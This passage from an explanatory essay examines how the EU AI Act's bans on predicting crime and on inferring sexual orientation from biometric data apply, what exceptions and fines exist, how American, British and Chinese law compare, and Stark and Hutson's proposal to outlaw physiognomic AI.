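The Act's exception is more worrying. It allows AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. In one of the Commission's examples, the police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they discussed buying weapons in dark-web chat groups, and an AI system then combines location data with sightings of their number plates. That use seems sensible, but the exception's wording doesn't require the AI's contribution to be reliable. Detectives with such evidence could probably also run the suspects' faces through a worthless classifier without breaking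 this ban.

The classifier would then count as "high-risk", which brings duties such as oversight by trained staff who understand the system's limits. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

It is less certain how the ban applies to private companies. It covers a firm that does this work for the police, or that has a legal duty to look for criminals, as banks do with money laundering. A firm that profiles customers in the ordinary course of business to protect its own interests falls outside the ban if any prediction of crime is "purely accidental and secondary". A shop that scans faces for likely shoplifters is protecting its own interests, but it is predicting crime deliberately.

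### The EU ban on inferring sexual orientation

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act forbids systems that categorise individual people from their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, or "sex life or sexual orientation". It therefore covers Kosinski's political classifier as well as the one for sexual orientation. The European Commission gives the example of a social media platform that guesses users' sexual orientation from their photographs to choose which advertisements to show them. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, repeats this example on its page *Prohibited practices*.

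The ban applies whether or not a system works. Another of the Commission's examples is a system that "claims to be capable of deducing" people's religion from their faces or tattoos. Writing the rule this way is sensible, because otherwise a company could defend itself by proving that its product did not work, and a regulator would have to prove that an ill-posed task had a correct answer.

However, the guidelines exclude categorising people by clothes or accessories, such as headscarves or crosses, because these are not biometric data. A company could therefore defend itself in court with an argument that critics of the dating-site study have made for years, that the classifier was picking up glasses, make-up and baseball caps. This defence probably wouldn't work for Wang and Kosinski's method, which begins by turning the face into numbers with a face-recognition network, but it might well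 work for a program that used only what people wear and where they pose. Such a program could still expose people's sexual orientation, since Dawei Wang's classifiers beat chance even with the middle of the picture covered.

There are two exceptions. The first covers a feature that is tied to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, such as a filter that lets shoppers try on a product. The advertising example does not meet these conditions. The second covers labelling or filtering lawfully obtained biometric data, such as checking that a training set includes enough people of each ethnic group. This exception ends with the words "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which read literally could allow many police uses. The Commission's examples are narrower, such as sorting images of child abuse by the victims' age or eye colour. A separate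 EU law on police data also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination by sexual orientation.

Several cases fall outside both bans or close to their edges:

| Use | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A university repeats the dating-site study | Outside the Act as research, though data-protection law applies |
| An intelligence agency scans faces for terrorists | Outside the Act if it is purely for national security |
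| A man uses an app at home to guess whether a friend is gay | His private use is exempt, but selling him the app is banned |
| An employer scores applicants' faces for conscientiousness | High-risk, but not covered by these two bans |
| A hospital estimates a patient's risk of dying from a photograph | Not covered by these two bans |

Both bans also apply to general-purpose models. The Commission expects AI companies to build in safeguards where they can and to forbid banned uses in their terms of service. It also expects customers not to bypass the safeguards. A chatbot's refusal to guess a person's sexual orientation therefore now has some legal backing in Europe.

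### Fines, amendments and the law elsewhere

A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Police forces are the most likely users of crime prediction, but each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. National regulators enforce the rules, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them.

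Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal left the list of prohibited practices unchanged, and that politicians who wanted changes were asking for additions. The amendment took effect in July 2026. Its new ban, on AI that makes fake nude images of people or child sexual abuse material, is unrelated to judging character from faces.

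Other countries mostly regulate the collection of biometric data, and put fewer limits on what anyone may infer from it. The best-known American state law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires companies to get written consent before they scan the geometry of someone's face, and lets people sue companies that don't. A company with consent could still use the scan to guess at the person's character. Britain kept the EU's data-protection rules after it left, so information about a person's sexual orientation has special protection there, but Britain has no equivalent of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 classes biometric data as sensitive and generally requires separate consent to use it.

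American courts can also keep bad science out of evidence. In a 1997 Supreme Court case, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a judge should exclude "junk science", such as testimony from a phrenologist who claimed to prove from a defendant's skull that he would be dangerous. A defence lawyer could make much the same argument against a face classifier. Excluding the classifier from evidence would not stop the police from using it to decide whom to investigate.

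### A proposal to abolish "physiognomic AI"

The broadest proposal comes from Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, a law-review article that calls these systems "the automation of the caliper". They want American lawmakers to reject the whole category as oppressive and unjust, and suggest three legal routes:

- Consumer law would declare physiognomic AI unfair and deceptive *per se*, so that a regulator would not have to prove in each case that it had misled or harmed anyone.
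- Biometric privacy laws would forbid it outright.
- Civil rights law would keep it out of "places of public accommodation", such as shops, hotels and restaurants.

Consumer law works well against Faception and the bear app, since both sell claims about people that they can't support. It works less well against a classifier that has some accuracy. Classifiers for sexual orientation have beaten chance in three separate collections of dating photographs, although Stark and Hutson write that such systems predict no better than "random number generators or hand-coded scoring". A company that sold one and published honest error rates would not be deceiving its customers. Lawmakers would have to ban it as unfair because of what it does to the people in the pictures, which is a better reason for a ban than deception.

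The weak point of Stark and Hutson's proposal is its definition of physiognomic AI, which includes software that uses people's physical or behavioural characteristics to infer their "body composition, protected class status, perceived character, capabilities, and future social outcomes". Because age and disability are protected classes in American law, the definition, read literally, would cover a program that estimates cancer patients' ages from their faces to help predict survival, or one that recognises a genetic disorder in a child. The Copenhagen researchers' program might fall outside it, if death does not count as a "social" outcome. Stark and Hutson address counterarguments about accessibility and innovation, but a doctor would want a clear exemption in the law.

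A legislature could avoid the problem by listing the forbidden inferences, as the EU did. The EU's guidelines expressly allow software to sort patients by skin or eye colour when this helps diagnose cancer. But a list protects people only against the inferences its drafters thought of. Article 5(1)(g) names religion and sexual orientation. It does not mention intelligence or honesty, so a company that claims to see either in a face can still look for customers in Europe.
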